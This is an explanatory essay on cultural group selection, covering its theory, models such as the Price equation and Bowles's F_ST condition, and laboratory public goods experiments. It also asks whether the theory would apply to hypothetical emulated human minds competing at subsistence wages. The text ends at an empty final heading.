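# Cultural group selection and cooperative norms: the human record and the case of emulated minds

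## The theory and the question about emulated minds

Cultural group selection is a hypothesis about why people cooperate with unrelated strangers. It holds that socially learned traits such as honesty, mutual aid or obedience to common rules spread because groups that have them grow, survive, win, attract members or are imitated more often than other groups. Anthropologists and biologists developed the idea to explain the human past, and it has since entered a debate about the future. If engineers one day learn to run copies of human minds as software, and those copies compete for work, would competition favour decency among them, as it may have among people?

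### Why large-scale cooperation is a puzzle

People pay taxes for roads they will never use and serve in armies of strangers. Evolutionary biologists find this hard to explain. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) restates the old difficulty that natural selection should remove any behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success to benefit someone else.

The obstacle is the free rider, who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. Suppose ten villagers each have $10 they can put into a common fund, which is doubled and split equally among all ten. If everyone contributes, each ends up with $20. If one villager keeps her $10, the fund pays everyone $18, so she ends up with $28 and the others with $18. A village where everyone contributes ends up twice as rich as one where nobody does, but in any mixed village the free riders end up richer than the contributors,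 so neighbours who copy whoever is doing best will copy the free riders.

Norms can change this calculation. A norm is a standard of behaviour shared in a group, whose violation draws disapproval or punishment. A villager who pays in $10 gets $2 of it back, so withholding gains her $8, and a fine of more than $8 makes paying the better choice. But someone has to make the effort to fine her, and punishment can sustain any rule, a harmful taboo as easily as a useful tax. So punishment alone doesn't explain why so many societies have settled on norms that serve the group.

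### From Darwin's tribes to the modern theory

Charles Darwin offered an answer in *The Descent of Man* (1871; reprinted online by Classics in the History of Psychology). He imagined tribes at war. The tribe with more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would win because its fighters could rely on each other, whereas "selfish and contentious people will not cohere". That tribe would spread until one with even more such members defeated it. Darwin also saw the free-rider problem, since the bravest men would die in larger numbers than the rest.

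Darwin's list of the qualities that help a tribe win includes obedience. Citing the essayist Walter Bagehot, he remarked that any form of government is better than none. The virtues on the list also help comrades, but in a fight against another group. Researchers now use the term parochial cooperation for cooperation within one's own group combined with indifference or hostility toward outsiders. A theory that begins with war does not by itself give a reason to expect kindness beyond the tribe.

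Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the idea its modern form from the 1980s onward, and Joseph Henrich and others have extended it. Their main change was to apply it to culture instead of genes. Selection between groups requires groups that differ, and migration erodes genetic differences because newcomers bring their genes with them and have children. Customs can survive migration if newcomers or their children adopt the local ones. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a review of research on how migrants take up new cultures, points out that migration without such adjustment breaks down the differences between groups. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) identifies two forces that keep a group's norms in place, which are people's habit of copying the majority around them and the punishment of those who deviate.

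Group-beneficial norms can then spread by three routes. In the first, some groups outgrow or outlast others. The Hutterites, a communal religious people in North America, favour large families and lose few members to the outside world, so their customs spread as their population grows. This route also includes defeat and collapse, although a group can disappear while its members live on. For example, people captured by the Comanche, and their children, became Comanche within a generation or two.

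Practices can spread by imitation without any group disappearing. In the nineteenth century, German dye makers hired university-trained chemists, set up the first industrial research laboratories and overtook the British firms that had founded the industry. British and American companies, universities and governments later copied the German arrangement on a large scale.

Norms also spread through migration. Migrants leave countries with weak courts and little civic cooperation for countries with stronger courts and more cooperation, and where they adopt local norms, more people follow the norms of the better-run society. By existing estimates, one group takes centuries to replace another, but imitation and migration can spread norms much faster.

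Theorists disagree about whether cultural group selection produces people who really sacrifice their own interests. In earlier versions of the theory, it does: people who copy the majority pick up habits that leave them worse off, and competition between groups preserves those habits. Boyd has more recently described the process as equilibrium selection. Each group has already settled on a self-sustaining set of norms, which nobody gains by breaking alone, and competition between groups decides which set spreads. People in the winning group therefore behave well because they would not benefit from misbehaving. The difference matters for applying the theory to new kinds of minds, because the second version gives reason to expect good conduct only while the norms are enforced.

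### What the theory has to show, and its rivals

The case for cultural group selection rests on four claims, and failure of any of the first three would sink it.

1. Culture is inherited. People must pass norms on faithfully enough for differences to last. Children will copy even the pointless steps in an adult's demonstration, while chimpanzees tend to copy only those that get the food.
2. Groups differ in their norms. Researchers ran a bargaining game with two peoples who share a Tanzanian village. The Sukuma offered their partners some of the largest shares ever measured, and the Pimbwe offered little.
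3. The differences affect success. This is the hardest claim to establish, because a group may win for reasons of climate, numbers or luck and carry its customs along as baggage.
4. Norms look fitted to group function. Villages that have managed a common pasture or fishery for generations, for instance, have ways of watching for cheats and punishing them.

Direct tests of these claims together are recent and few. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) studied herding peoples without central government who compete for livestock and grazing land. They found that the scale at which norms of cooperation apply matches the pattern of cultural differences between groups. The theory predicts this match, but a match at one moment does not prove that competition produced it.

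Four other explanations compete with the theory or complement it. The first is reciprocity and reputation, in which people help those who can return the favour or who will tell others about it. The second is kinship, since a gene for helping relatives can spread through the copies of it that those relatives carry. The third is self-interested bargaining, in which people notice that their rules work badly and negotiate better ones. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s, when they spent about ten years working out a fair way to share the fishing grounds. The fourth treats cooperation with strangers as a mistake, caused by a psychology that evolved in small bands and misfires in cities.

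The misfire account has lost some support. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a discussion of Boyd's book *A Different Kind of Animal*, notes that many hunter-gatherer groups are not small bands of close relatives, and that large-scale cooperation with non-kin has been common throughout human history. Bargaining is a more serious rival, because it can improve a group's rules even without competition from other groups. Reciprocity and group competition may depend on each other. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, used models and a behavioural experiment to argue that neither reliably supports cooperation alone, but that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

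Each explanation predicts something different for minds that can be copied. If kinship produced human cooperation, copies of one person should cooperate very well with each other and perhaps with nobody else. If reputation produced it, cooperation among emulated minds depends on whether a copy can inherit a good reputation or shed a bad one. If people bargained their way to decent rules, emulated people could presumably do so too, provided they had something to bargain with.

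### Emulations, forks and clans

An emulation here is a hypothetical software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In the usual proposal, technicians would cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, image them finely enough to see individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), trace the wiring and build a working computer model from the result. They would also need measurements from living brains for properties they can't observe in dead tissue, such as how strongly each cell responds.

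Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the newest full survey of the field. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes. For example, if a language model trained on somebody's diary were asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there was none.

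Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from the fact that software is easy to copy. To fork an emulation is to copy a running mind so that the copies then have separate experiences. If an emulated accountant forks into a hundred on Monday, by Friday there are a hundred accountants with the same childhood, training and temperament who have each had a different week. All the emulations descended from one scanned person form a clan of copies. An emulation firm is a business staffed by emulations from one or more clans.

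### Why copying would push wages down

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) summarizes the economic argument, which comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled emulation earns $50 an hour and the computer it runs on rents for $5. Anyone with the right to copy that emulation can make $45 an hour by renting another machine and running another copy. As more people do this, each new copy lowers the wage a little and raises the rent on computers. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage just covers the cost of hardware, bandwidth and whatever else an emulation needs to keep running. Economists call this a subsistence wage. Shulman compares such a market to a hybrid of today's software business and the population growth that Thomas Malthus described, in which the population grows until it uses up the surplus.

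Human wages can stay far above subsistence for generations, partly because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and parents do not have children to profit from the difference between wages and the cost of subsistence. A copy of an emulated mind is ready to work as soon as the file has been transferred.

Competition at that point would be severe. Suppose wages and rents have met at $8 an hour, and a new lineage of emulations appears that gets 5 per cent more done. It earns $8.40 and can bid up to that much for machines, so emulations that earn $8 can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. A small advantage of any kind therefore determines which emulations exist. Honest firms would take over if honesty saved them 5 per cent on audits, locks and lawyers, but they would lose to servile firms if servility saved more. Shulman expects the largest gains to go to what he calls superorganisms,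 groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims.

The argument depends on the assumptions that markets are close to perfectly competitive and that no authority limits the number of copies. A government that rationed copying could keep wages up, but Shulman doubts that one country could maintain such a policy alone if its rivals' economies were doubling every few weeks. That growth rate is itself a forecast that depends on the rest of the scenario.

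### The state of brain emulation in 2026

No human emulation exists, and nobody is close to making one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. At the time of their survey, researchers had complete wiring maps of the adult nervous system only for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. They had mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in it.

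Mapping a brain's wiring is also easier than recording its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues found no organism in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings covered about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system in the worm, usually too slowly to catch individual nerve impulses. They expect such recording to remain extremely difficult in whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future, so emulating a human brain will probably require inferring what cells do from how they look.

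The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, projects a cost of about $1 by 2030 and uses budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one. It identifies the shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier.

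In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and partners. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked into these videos in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from the senses to movement, and the maker of the best-known one acknowledged that it had been fitted to a single music track. The map records how many connections run between two cells, but not how strong they are, how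 long signals take or how each cell behaves electrically.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". This is an informed guess, since researchers still disagree about how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs.

Does the human precedent carry over to emulated minds, or did it depend on conditions that copying removes? People learned their norms slowly from neighbours, so groups stayed different for long enough to compete. Cheats had only one body each, so others could recognise, fine or expel them. The losers of a contest often survived to join or imitate the winners. An emulation could acquire a norm through a software edit, or cheat through a copy that disappears before anyone can punish it. At subsistence wages, the losers of a contest between emulations may not survive. But members of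 a clan of copies might know one another's characters better than villagers ever did.

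## Models of when group competition favours cooperation

Free riders end up richer than contributors in any mixed village, yet contributors can still become more common in the whole population. Suppose an upstream and a downstream village each have 100 people and the same doubling fund as before. Upstream, 90 people contribute, so contributors end up with $18 and free riders with $28. Downstream, only 10 contribute, so contributors end up with $2 and free riders with $12.

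Suppose that people leave successors, either children or imitators, in proportion to their income. In the next generation, contributors fall from 90 to 85 per cent of the upstream village and from 10 to 2 per cent of the downstream one. But the upstream village grows faster because it is richer, so contributors rise from 50 to 55 per cent of the two villages combined.

This works only because the villages differ so much. If they had started with 60 and 40 contributors, the overall share would have fallen from 50 to 35 per cent.

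### The condition for a costly trait to spread

Around 1970 the population geneticist George Price derived a general equation that separates what happens between groups from what happens within them. The condition under which group competition favours cooperation follows from it in four steps.

1. The change in a trait's frequency has two parts. One is the covariance, across groups, between a group's share of contributors and its average success. The other is the covariance between contributing and individual success inside each group, averaged over all groups. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together.)
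2. A covariance equals a variance multiplied by the slope of a line fitted through the data, as jstonge explains in *Cultural group selection for group-enthusiast physicists*. If total population stays constant, the change in frequency is Δp = V_B × b_G + V_W × b_i.
3. A trait that helps the group and costs the individual has a positive b_G and a negative b_i. It spreads if the gain between groups outweighs the loss within them, which means that b_G / (−b_i) must exceed V_W / V_B.
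4. F_ST is the share of all variation that lies between groups, or V_B / (V_B + V_W). So V_W / V_B equals (1 − F_ST) / F_ST, and the trait spreads when b_G / (−b_i) > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST.

Here V_B is the variance between groups in their share of contributors, and V_W is the average variance within groups. The slope b_G is the rise in a group's average success as its share of contributors goes from zero to one. The slope b_i is the change in one person's success if she switches from free riding to contributing.

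In the villages, b_G is $10, because each villager earns $20 instead of $10 if everyone contributes. A villager who contributes gives up $10 and gets only 20 cents of it back, so b_i is about −$10 and the ratio of advantage to cost is about 1. The ratio has to exceed only 0.56 when the villages have 90 and 10 contributors (F_ST = 0.64), but it would have to exceed 24 if they had 60 and 40 (F_ST = 0.04).

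| F_ST | Between-group advantage needed for each unit of within-group cost |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 99 |
| 0.1 | more than 9 |
| 0.5 | more than 1 |

Small differences in F_ST matter most when F_ST is low. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the required ratio from 99 to 49, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly changes the ratio.

In *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, Bowles (2006) used this condition to ask whether prehistoric groups differed enough to let genes for altruism spread. In his model, each group faces a contest, which can be a war or a natural disaster, with probability k per generation. Groups that fail disappear, and the survivors double in size, take over the empty land and split in two. Bowles assumed that all habitable land was already full, so altruism could spread only by helping a group gain territory.

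For large groups, Bowles's condition becomes F_ST / (1 − F_ST) > (1 − t)c / (2kλ_A). Here c is what an altruist loses by being altruistic, λ_A is the effect of altruists on their group's chance of surviving a contest, and t is the fraction of each person's gains that the group redistributes, for example by sharing food beyond the family. Bowles calls such practices reproductive levelling because they narrow the gap between altruists and everyone else.

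Among recent hunter-gatherers the median genetic F_ST was 0.076, so altruism can spread only if its advantage to the group is about 12 times its cost to the altruist. Suppose a group faces a contest in one generation out of ten (an invented figure), and groups made up entirely of altruists always survive while groups without any always fail. Altruism could then spread if it reduced a person's expected offspring by less than 1.6 per cent. If two-thirds of gains were redistributed, which Bowles considered plausible for foragers, the limit would triple to 4.9 per cent. Bowles concluded that lethal competition could account for human altruism, although researchers still debate how often such contests happened.

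In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath applied the same condition to culture. Cultural differences between neighbouring groups are roughly ten times as large as genetic ones, so the required ratio is much lower for norms.

### What keeps groups different

If nothing stops them, free riders will eventually take over even the upstream village, and migrants from downstream will speed this up. Cultural group selection therefore needs forces that maintain the differences between groups.

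Conformist learning is one such force. If 80 per cent of a village contributes, a newcomer who copies a random neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of becoming a contributor, which leaves the village as mixed as before. A conformist is more likely than that to copy the majority, and might have a 90 per cent chance of contributing. The minority habit therefore becomes rarer as newcomers learn.

Payoffs for coordination can do the same without any special psychology. A trader who arrives with foreign weights and measures will find few customers until she adopts the local ones. Punishment works similarly, since a newcomer who breaks local rules soon learns that doing so brings penalties.

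Group markers such as dialect and dress affect whom people copy. Preschool children, for instance, prefer to learn from adults who share their accent. Migrants' children therefore pick up local customs more readily than local children pick up migrants' customs.

Complicated institutions are also hard to copy. An irrigation system may depend on a judge, a calendar and unwritten understandings, and perhaps no single villager knows them all. If visitors copy only the written rules, the system may not work for them at home.

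Competition between groups reduces the differences it depends on, because losing groups join winning ones, imitate them or die out. The theory therefore works only if other forces create differences at least as fast as competition removes them.

### Punishment can stabilise good and bad norms

In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can make almost any behaviour stable if punishers lose little and the people they punish lose a lot. The table gives an invented example with two rules, one to maintain the well and one to leave the best field unplanted. Each villager starts with $10, obeying either rule costs $3, and breaking it brings an $8 fine. Only maintaining the well earns anything, $5 for every villager.

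| Rule that everyone enforces | Payoff for obeying | Payoff for breaking it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Help maintain the well | $12 | $7 |
| Leave the best field unplanted | $7 | $2 |

A villager loses $5 by disobeying either rule, so she has the same reason to observe the useless taboo as to maintain the well, even though the taboo leaves everyone with less than the $10 they would have with no rule. That a norm has lasted for centuries is therefore poor evidence that it is useful. In this theory, competition between the $12 villages and the $7 ones has to select the good norms.

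Punishing also takes effort, so a villager might obey the rule herself but leave the fining to others. In Boyd and Richerson's solution, people also punish those who fail to punish. This takes little effort once nearly everyone obeys, because there are few offenders. Many communities that share a pasture or fishery use a simpler solution, letting whoever catches a cheat keep the fine.

Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse compared 60 cultures and found that people approved of much the same things, including helping kin, helping the group, returning favours and being brave. We would expect moral codes to vary much more if chance and punishment alone determined norms. Perhaps competition has already eliminated the groups with the worst norms. Or perhaps people rarely accept rules that harm them in the first place, which would leave fewer harmful norms for competition to eliminate.

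### Three versions of the theory

Theorists have combined these ingredients in three ways, which differ in what would happen if groups stopped competing.

In one version, blind copying sustains costly cooperation. For example, a religious community whose members help each other might live next to a secular one where nobody helps. Some believers always start free riding and do better than those who help, but conformity keeps most people, including migrants, in line with the local majority. The religious community then grows at its neighbour's expense.

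In another version, punishment and reputation maintain norms, so cooperators do no worse than free riders in their own group. Boyd now favours this version, called equilibrium selection.

In the remaining version, costly institutions survive only because groups compete. Peter Turchin and colleagues have modelled how such institutions spread through warfare. A state may need tax collectors and trained officials to field a large army, but its members have reasons to evade the taxes and undermine the offices. The institutions last because states that let them decay lose wars. This version does not depend on people conforming or wanting to punish others.

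Only the version with costly institutions depends on continued competition. If a state defeated its last rival, its institutions would probably become simpler and cheaper. Blind copying and punishment could each maintain cooperation for a long time without rivals. But they could maintain bad norms just as well, and the group would face no outside pressure to change them.

### Generosity and hostility evolving together

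Bowles's condition covers only how people treat their own group. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles published a model in which simulated people could also be either tolerant or hostile toward outsiders. Neither generosity nor hostility could spread alone, because generous people made sacrifices that free riders in their group avoided, and hostile people risked their lives in fights and missed opportunities to deal with outsiders. The two traits could spread together, because hostility led to wars, and groups with many generous fighters won them.

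Bowles makes the same argument about human ancestors in a later essay, quoted in Bownds (2008). People with both traits, he argues, may have provoked conflicts over scarce resources and also helped their groups to win them. If he is right, the same process made people willing to die for their comrades and to kill strangers. The model shows only that this could have happened under conditions that Choi and Bowles considered likely for early humans.

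The result also depends on groups competing by fighting. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, suggest that economic exchange might have a different effect. If outsiders offer goods unavailable at home, or help after a local disaster, selection could favour generosity toward them and skill in dealing with foreign customs.

### The dispute over kin selection

Some evolutionary biologists object that group selection is just kin selection under another name. According to Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory, an act that reduces the actor's fitness can spread when rB > C, where C is the actor's loss of fitness, B is the gain to others, and r measures how much more likely than average the beneficiaries are to carry the same trait.

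In simple cases the algebra supports the objection. Suppose each contributor loses c, and full contribution gives everyone in the group b. Then b_G is b − c, and in a large group b_i is −c. Substituting these into the condition and rearranging gives F_ST × b > c, which is Hamilton's rule with F_ST in place of r.

Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, accepts the equivalence but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the theories that seemed to replace group selection turned out to be different ways of accounting for the same causes. Some researchers doubt that the two approaches are equivalent when the benefit of cooperating depends on how many others cooperate.

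This dispute matters less for culture than its intensity suggests. Under either accounting method, a trait that disadvantages its bearers can spread only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. For genes, this usually means living among relatives, but for norms it can mean living among unrelated people who grew up with the same rules.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as altruism. Suppose that ten villagers have a fund that multiplies contributions by fifteen and divides the total equally among them. A villager who contributes $10 gets $15 back, so she gains by contributing, but a free rider still ends up $10 ahead of her. Kin selection theorists would call her contribution self-interested because it leaves her better off, while many group selection theorists would call it altruistic because she does worse than the free rider. Such behaviour can spread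 even when groups form at random.

### Do people copy cooperation?

Other critics dispute the psychological assumptions. When Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues let players in economic games see who had earned most, many copied the high earners, who tended to be the most selfish, and cooperation fell. Critics add that experimenters seldom find blind conformity, especially in games about cooperation. People tend to use whatever information will help them earn more.

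These findings seriously weaken the version based on blind copying, but they weaken the one based on punishment less. If villagers fine free riders heavily enough, free riders no longer earn the most, and people who copy the top earners end up obeying the norm. People may also copy members of other villages. Boyd and Richerson have shown in a model that a good norm can spread quickly when members of poorer groups imitate those of richer ones.

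The punishment version works best if people punish offenders simply because they broke a rule. But in experiments by Max Krasnow and colleagues, people punished selectively, when doing so was likely to bring them better treatment in future. People who punish this way may not punish an offender they will never meet again.

Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, modelled how a willingness to follow norms could first evolve. Their simulated people lived in groups of 16 and could cooperate, punish, do both or do neither. Each person weighed material gain against two social motives: following the group's moral code and doing what most others were doing. Genes determined the strength of these motives. The researchers tried 121 moral codes, which put different weights on cooperating and punishing, and ran each simulation for 30,000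 generations. Half of each group moved elsewhere every generation.

Respect for the moral code evolved mainly when the code required people to punish. More than 80 per cent of people then cooperated, and between 30 and 50 per cent punished. Codes that put heavy weight on cooperation itself did worse. When a code put the greatest possible weight on cooperating and half as much on punishing, only about 3 per cent cooperated, probably because people who respected such a code bore the burden of cooperating while their neighbours enjoyed the benefits.

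Conformity did not evolve when it started near zero, which fits the critics' doubts. But our ancestors could have become conformists for other reasons, such as learning which foods were safe. When Kido and Takezawa started the simulation with moderately conformist people, conformity could also support a cooperative society. However, they built the moral codes into the model, and none favoured selfishness. The model therefore explains how people could come to follow good norms, but not how competition between groups would favour those norms over bad ones.

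### Selection without reproduction

The derivation above leaves out the term in Price's full equation for changes that occur while a trait passes from one individual to the next. For genes this term is usually small, because offspring inherit nearly exact copies, but people alter what they learn. If ten generations of villagers each make a tax rule slightly fairer before teaching it to their children, the village ends up with a well-designed tax even though no group has beaten another. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that biases in how people transmit culture may explain its apparent design better than selection does. If so, norms that suit a society's needs are weak evidence of past group competition.

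In Bowles's model, successful groups split into daughter groups, much as cells do. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* objects that real societies typically lack this kind of independent reproduction. It follows the biologist Daniel McShea in distinguishing three ways to succeed under selection: lasting longer, growing larger and leaving more offspring. McShea thinks that only differences in offspring produce the intricate adaptations of organisms, and that human societies mostly last or grow. A norm can still become more common because its society lasts or grows, but the objection weakens the expectation that competition will build societies as finely coordinated as a body.

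### When differences between groups slow progress

The F_ST condition also assumes that the cost and benefit of cooperating stay the same however many others cooperate. Beheim and Bell examined what happens when they don't. In some games, larger differences between groups still help cooperation. For example, hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone do best if they all go for the stag, and groups of stag hunters can outcompete groups of hare hunters.

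In other cases, large differences between groups can hinder cooperation. Whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia, need a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail out the boat. If one village had only harpooners and the next only helmsmen, F_ST would be at its maximum, but neither village could catch whales. Something similar can happen when people need to agree on a standard. A uniform village that has settled on the worse of two standards may stay with it, because nobody gains by switching alone. In a more mixed village, enough people may already use the better standard for it to take over.

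Differences between groups can help or hinder in these games, depending partly on how common the better trait already is. Beheim and Bell therefore warn against comparing F_ST values from different societies without knowing what kind of interaction is involved. Clans of identical copies could differ from each other about as much as any groups can. This would favour costly sacrifice for the clan but might hinder work that needs several kinds of mind.

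## Laboratory experiments on competition between groups and individuals

The models depend on assumptions about how people react to rival groups, free riders and fines. Economists and psychologists test these assumptions by paying volunteers to play games, most often the public goods game. This game works like the villagers' common fund, except that each player decides privately how much of her money to contribute.

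### A round with and without rivals

In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) gave four players 20 units of money each, doubled whatever they put into a shared pot, and split it equally. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 160 units and each player ends up with 40. If one of them keeps her 20 units, the pot grows from 60 to 120 and everyone receives 30, so she ends up with 50 and the others with 30. In most experiments of this kind, people start by contributing about half their money and contribute less as the rounds go by.

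Puurtinen and Mappes then added competition between groups. After each round, a computer paired groups at random and compared their total earnings. The poorer group paid the richer one twice the difference. The table shows the outcome when a group of four contributors is paired with a group that has one free rider.

| Player | Earnings without rivalry | Earnings with rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the fully contributing group | 40 | 50 |
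| Contributor in the other group | 30 | 20 |
| Free rider in the other group | 50 | 40 |

The free rider still ends up 20 units ahead of the others in her group. But if she had contributed, the two groups would have tied and she would still have earned 40 units, so contributing costs the individual nothing when rivalry is this strong.

192 Finnish students played ten rounds of each version. They played anonymously and joined a new group every round, so they could not build reputations or take revenge. They earned an average of 333 units when groups competed and 251 when they did not, which means they contributed about two-thirds of their money instead of a quarter. When groups competed, they also reported more anger at free riders (by 14 points on a 100-point scale) and slightly more guilt about earning more than the rest of their group (by 5 points).

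*Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* briefly surveys experiments with other rules, in which groups competed for a prize or for a higher rate of return. Contributions also rose in each of these. Francois and colleagues have looked for the same effect in workplaces. But rivals may not be necessary. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, discuss a finding that contributions rise just as much when a group only has to reach a fixed target. If so, rivalry works mainly by changing what a contributor earns, and an employer or a government could get the same result without making any group lose.

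### Eliminating groups or eliminating individuals

In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) told some of their 168 students in Valencia that the lowest-earning third of groups would drop out after ten rounds, and told others that the lowest-earning third of individuals would. Those who dropped out stayed at their computers and kept receiving their allowance, so they lost only the chance to gain from cooperating. A third set of students only learned how their group ranked, and the rest played the ordinary game.

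| Condition | Average contribution, first ten rounds | Average contribution, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest groups drop out | 92% | 62% |
| Weakest individuals drop out | 36% | 23% |
| Groups learn their rank | 42% | 35% |
| Ordinary game | 35% | 25% |

Threatening individuals with elimination did not raise contributions, because free riders earn the most within any group and contributing increases a person's risk of elimination. Competition raised contributions only when each group survived or failed as a unit. The same distinction would matter in a labour market for emulated minds, where a customer might replace either a whole team or only its least profitable member.

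This experiment also differs greatly from cultural group selection. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and no copies of the winning groups replaced the losers. Winners and losers behaved much alike in the first ten rounds. Contributions rose because players anticipated the threat. Once it had passed, the survivors' contributions fell from 85 to 28 per cent over the last ten rounds, by which time the survivors no longer differed significantly from the other groups. Experiments like this can show how adults, with norms they have learned over a lifetime, respond to an incentive within an hour or two, but not how generations of competition change the norms that children learn.

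### Moving to groups that punish

Migration is easier to study in a laboratory than inheritance. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk 2007) reports an experiment that Gürerk ran with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, first published in *Science* in 2006. In sets of 12, 84 people played 30 rounds. In every round, each player chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then played a public goods game with the others who had made the same choice. In the community with sanctions, a player could spend one unit either to take three units from another member or to give another member one unit.

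Only 37 per cent of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round. At first, free riders earned about 50 units in the community without sanctions and 30 in the one with them. In the second round free riding increased in the community without sanctions, as we would expect if players copied the top earners. Free riders then had fewer contributors to exploit, and their earnings fell. From the fifth round onward, people who contributed heavily in the community with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other one. By the last round 93 per cent of players had chosen sanctions. Over the whole experiment, members of the community with sanctions contributed 91 per cent of their money, compared with 14 per cent in the other community.

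Copying high earners lowered cooperation in the experiments by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, but here it could spread cooperation because players could compare communities, and punishers in one community had reduced free riders' earnings.

Self-interest does not explain why 63 per cent of newcomers started punishing as soon as they moved, since they could have contributed and left the fining to others. Punishing came to cost little, as Boyd and Richerson's model predicts. Towards the end, contributors who punished earned under 2 per cent less than those who did not.

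The process started with the 13 per cent of all players who, in the first round, chose sanctions, contributed at least 15 of their 20 units and punished low contributors. It may be fortunate that so few people could start it, because many people don't punish at all. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, ran six economic games with 2,010 people from representative British and American samples, and found that the most common strategy was never to punish.

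Gürerk also tested communities that allowed only rewards. Cooperation in them started fairly well but declined, because members mostly rewarded people who were already contributing. In a further experiment, players read about the results of earlier sessions before choosing a community. They joined the punishing community more readily, reached full cooperation sooner and needed less punishment. This is a small-scale version of one generation learning from another, although the experimenters, rather than the earlier players, passed on the results.

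The main result has held up reasonably well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all their criteria for success in five cities. In Oxford only 64 per cent of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw members of the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more than the rest. Players in the original experiment were reluctant to accept sanctions at first, but in the replication more than half of the players in every city chose them from the start. All seven laboratories used the original prices, so we don't know whether sanctions would still prevail if punishing cost more or hurt offenders less.

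### Punishment in groups that fight each other

In Gürerk's experiment, communities competed for members but could not harm each other. Lauri Sääksvuori, Tapio Mappes and Mikael Puurtinen had groups that could punish compete directly with groups that could not. Members of the punishing groups did better, and people became more willing to pay for punishment as competition between groups intensified. Punishment also made earnings more equal within groups, which weakens selection against cooperators. In a press report on the study, *Selfless behaviour brings success for all* (2011), Sääksvuori compared the players to footballers who play more as a team when there is a cup to win. Competition between groups doesn't seem to make punishment less discriminating. In the experiments reported in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, players spent about as much on punishing cooperators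 when groups competed as when they did not.

However, in these games contributions create wealth. *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2007) studied a contest in which effort only takes a prize away from someone else. Suppose two sides buy lottery tickets, and the winning ticket brings $10 to every member of the side that holds it. Each side has an even chance whether both spend $2.50 or both spend $20, but at the higher amount they waste another $35 between them.

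In theory, a group of four should spend no more in total on tickets than one person would. Each member benefits just as much from a ticket that a team-mate buys, and so has a reason to let the others pay. In the experiment, groups spent far more than individuals did, and both spent more than the theory predicts. When members could punish each other, groups spent even more.

Punishment therefore made people contribute to their group's effort whether or not it was worthwhile. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise a useless taboo within a village. In a contest like this one it can do more damage, because when punishment makes one group spend more, the other has to spend more too. Whether competition between disciplined groups leaves everyone better off depends on whether they compete by producing things or by fighting over them.

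People can take part in such conflicts without hating the other side. Mäs and Dijkstra (2014), in *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?*, found no evidence that participants wanted to harm outsiders, but they still contributed a lot to the conflict, especially after talking with members of their own group. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, players could contribute to a local pot or to a global one that benefited every group, and they punished outsiders about as much as insiders.

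### Repeated dealings and group competition together

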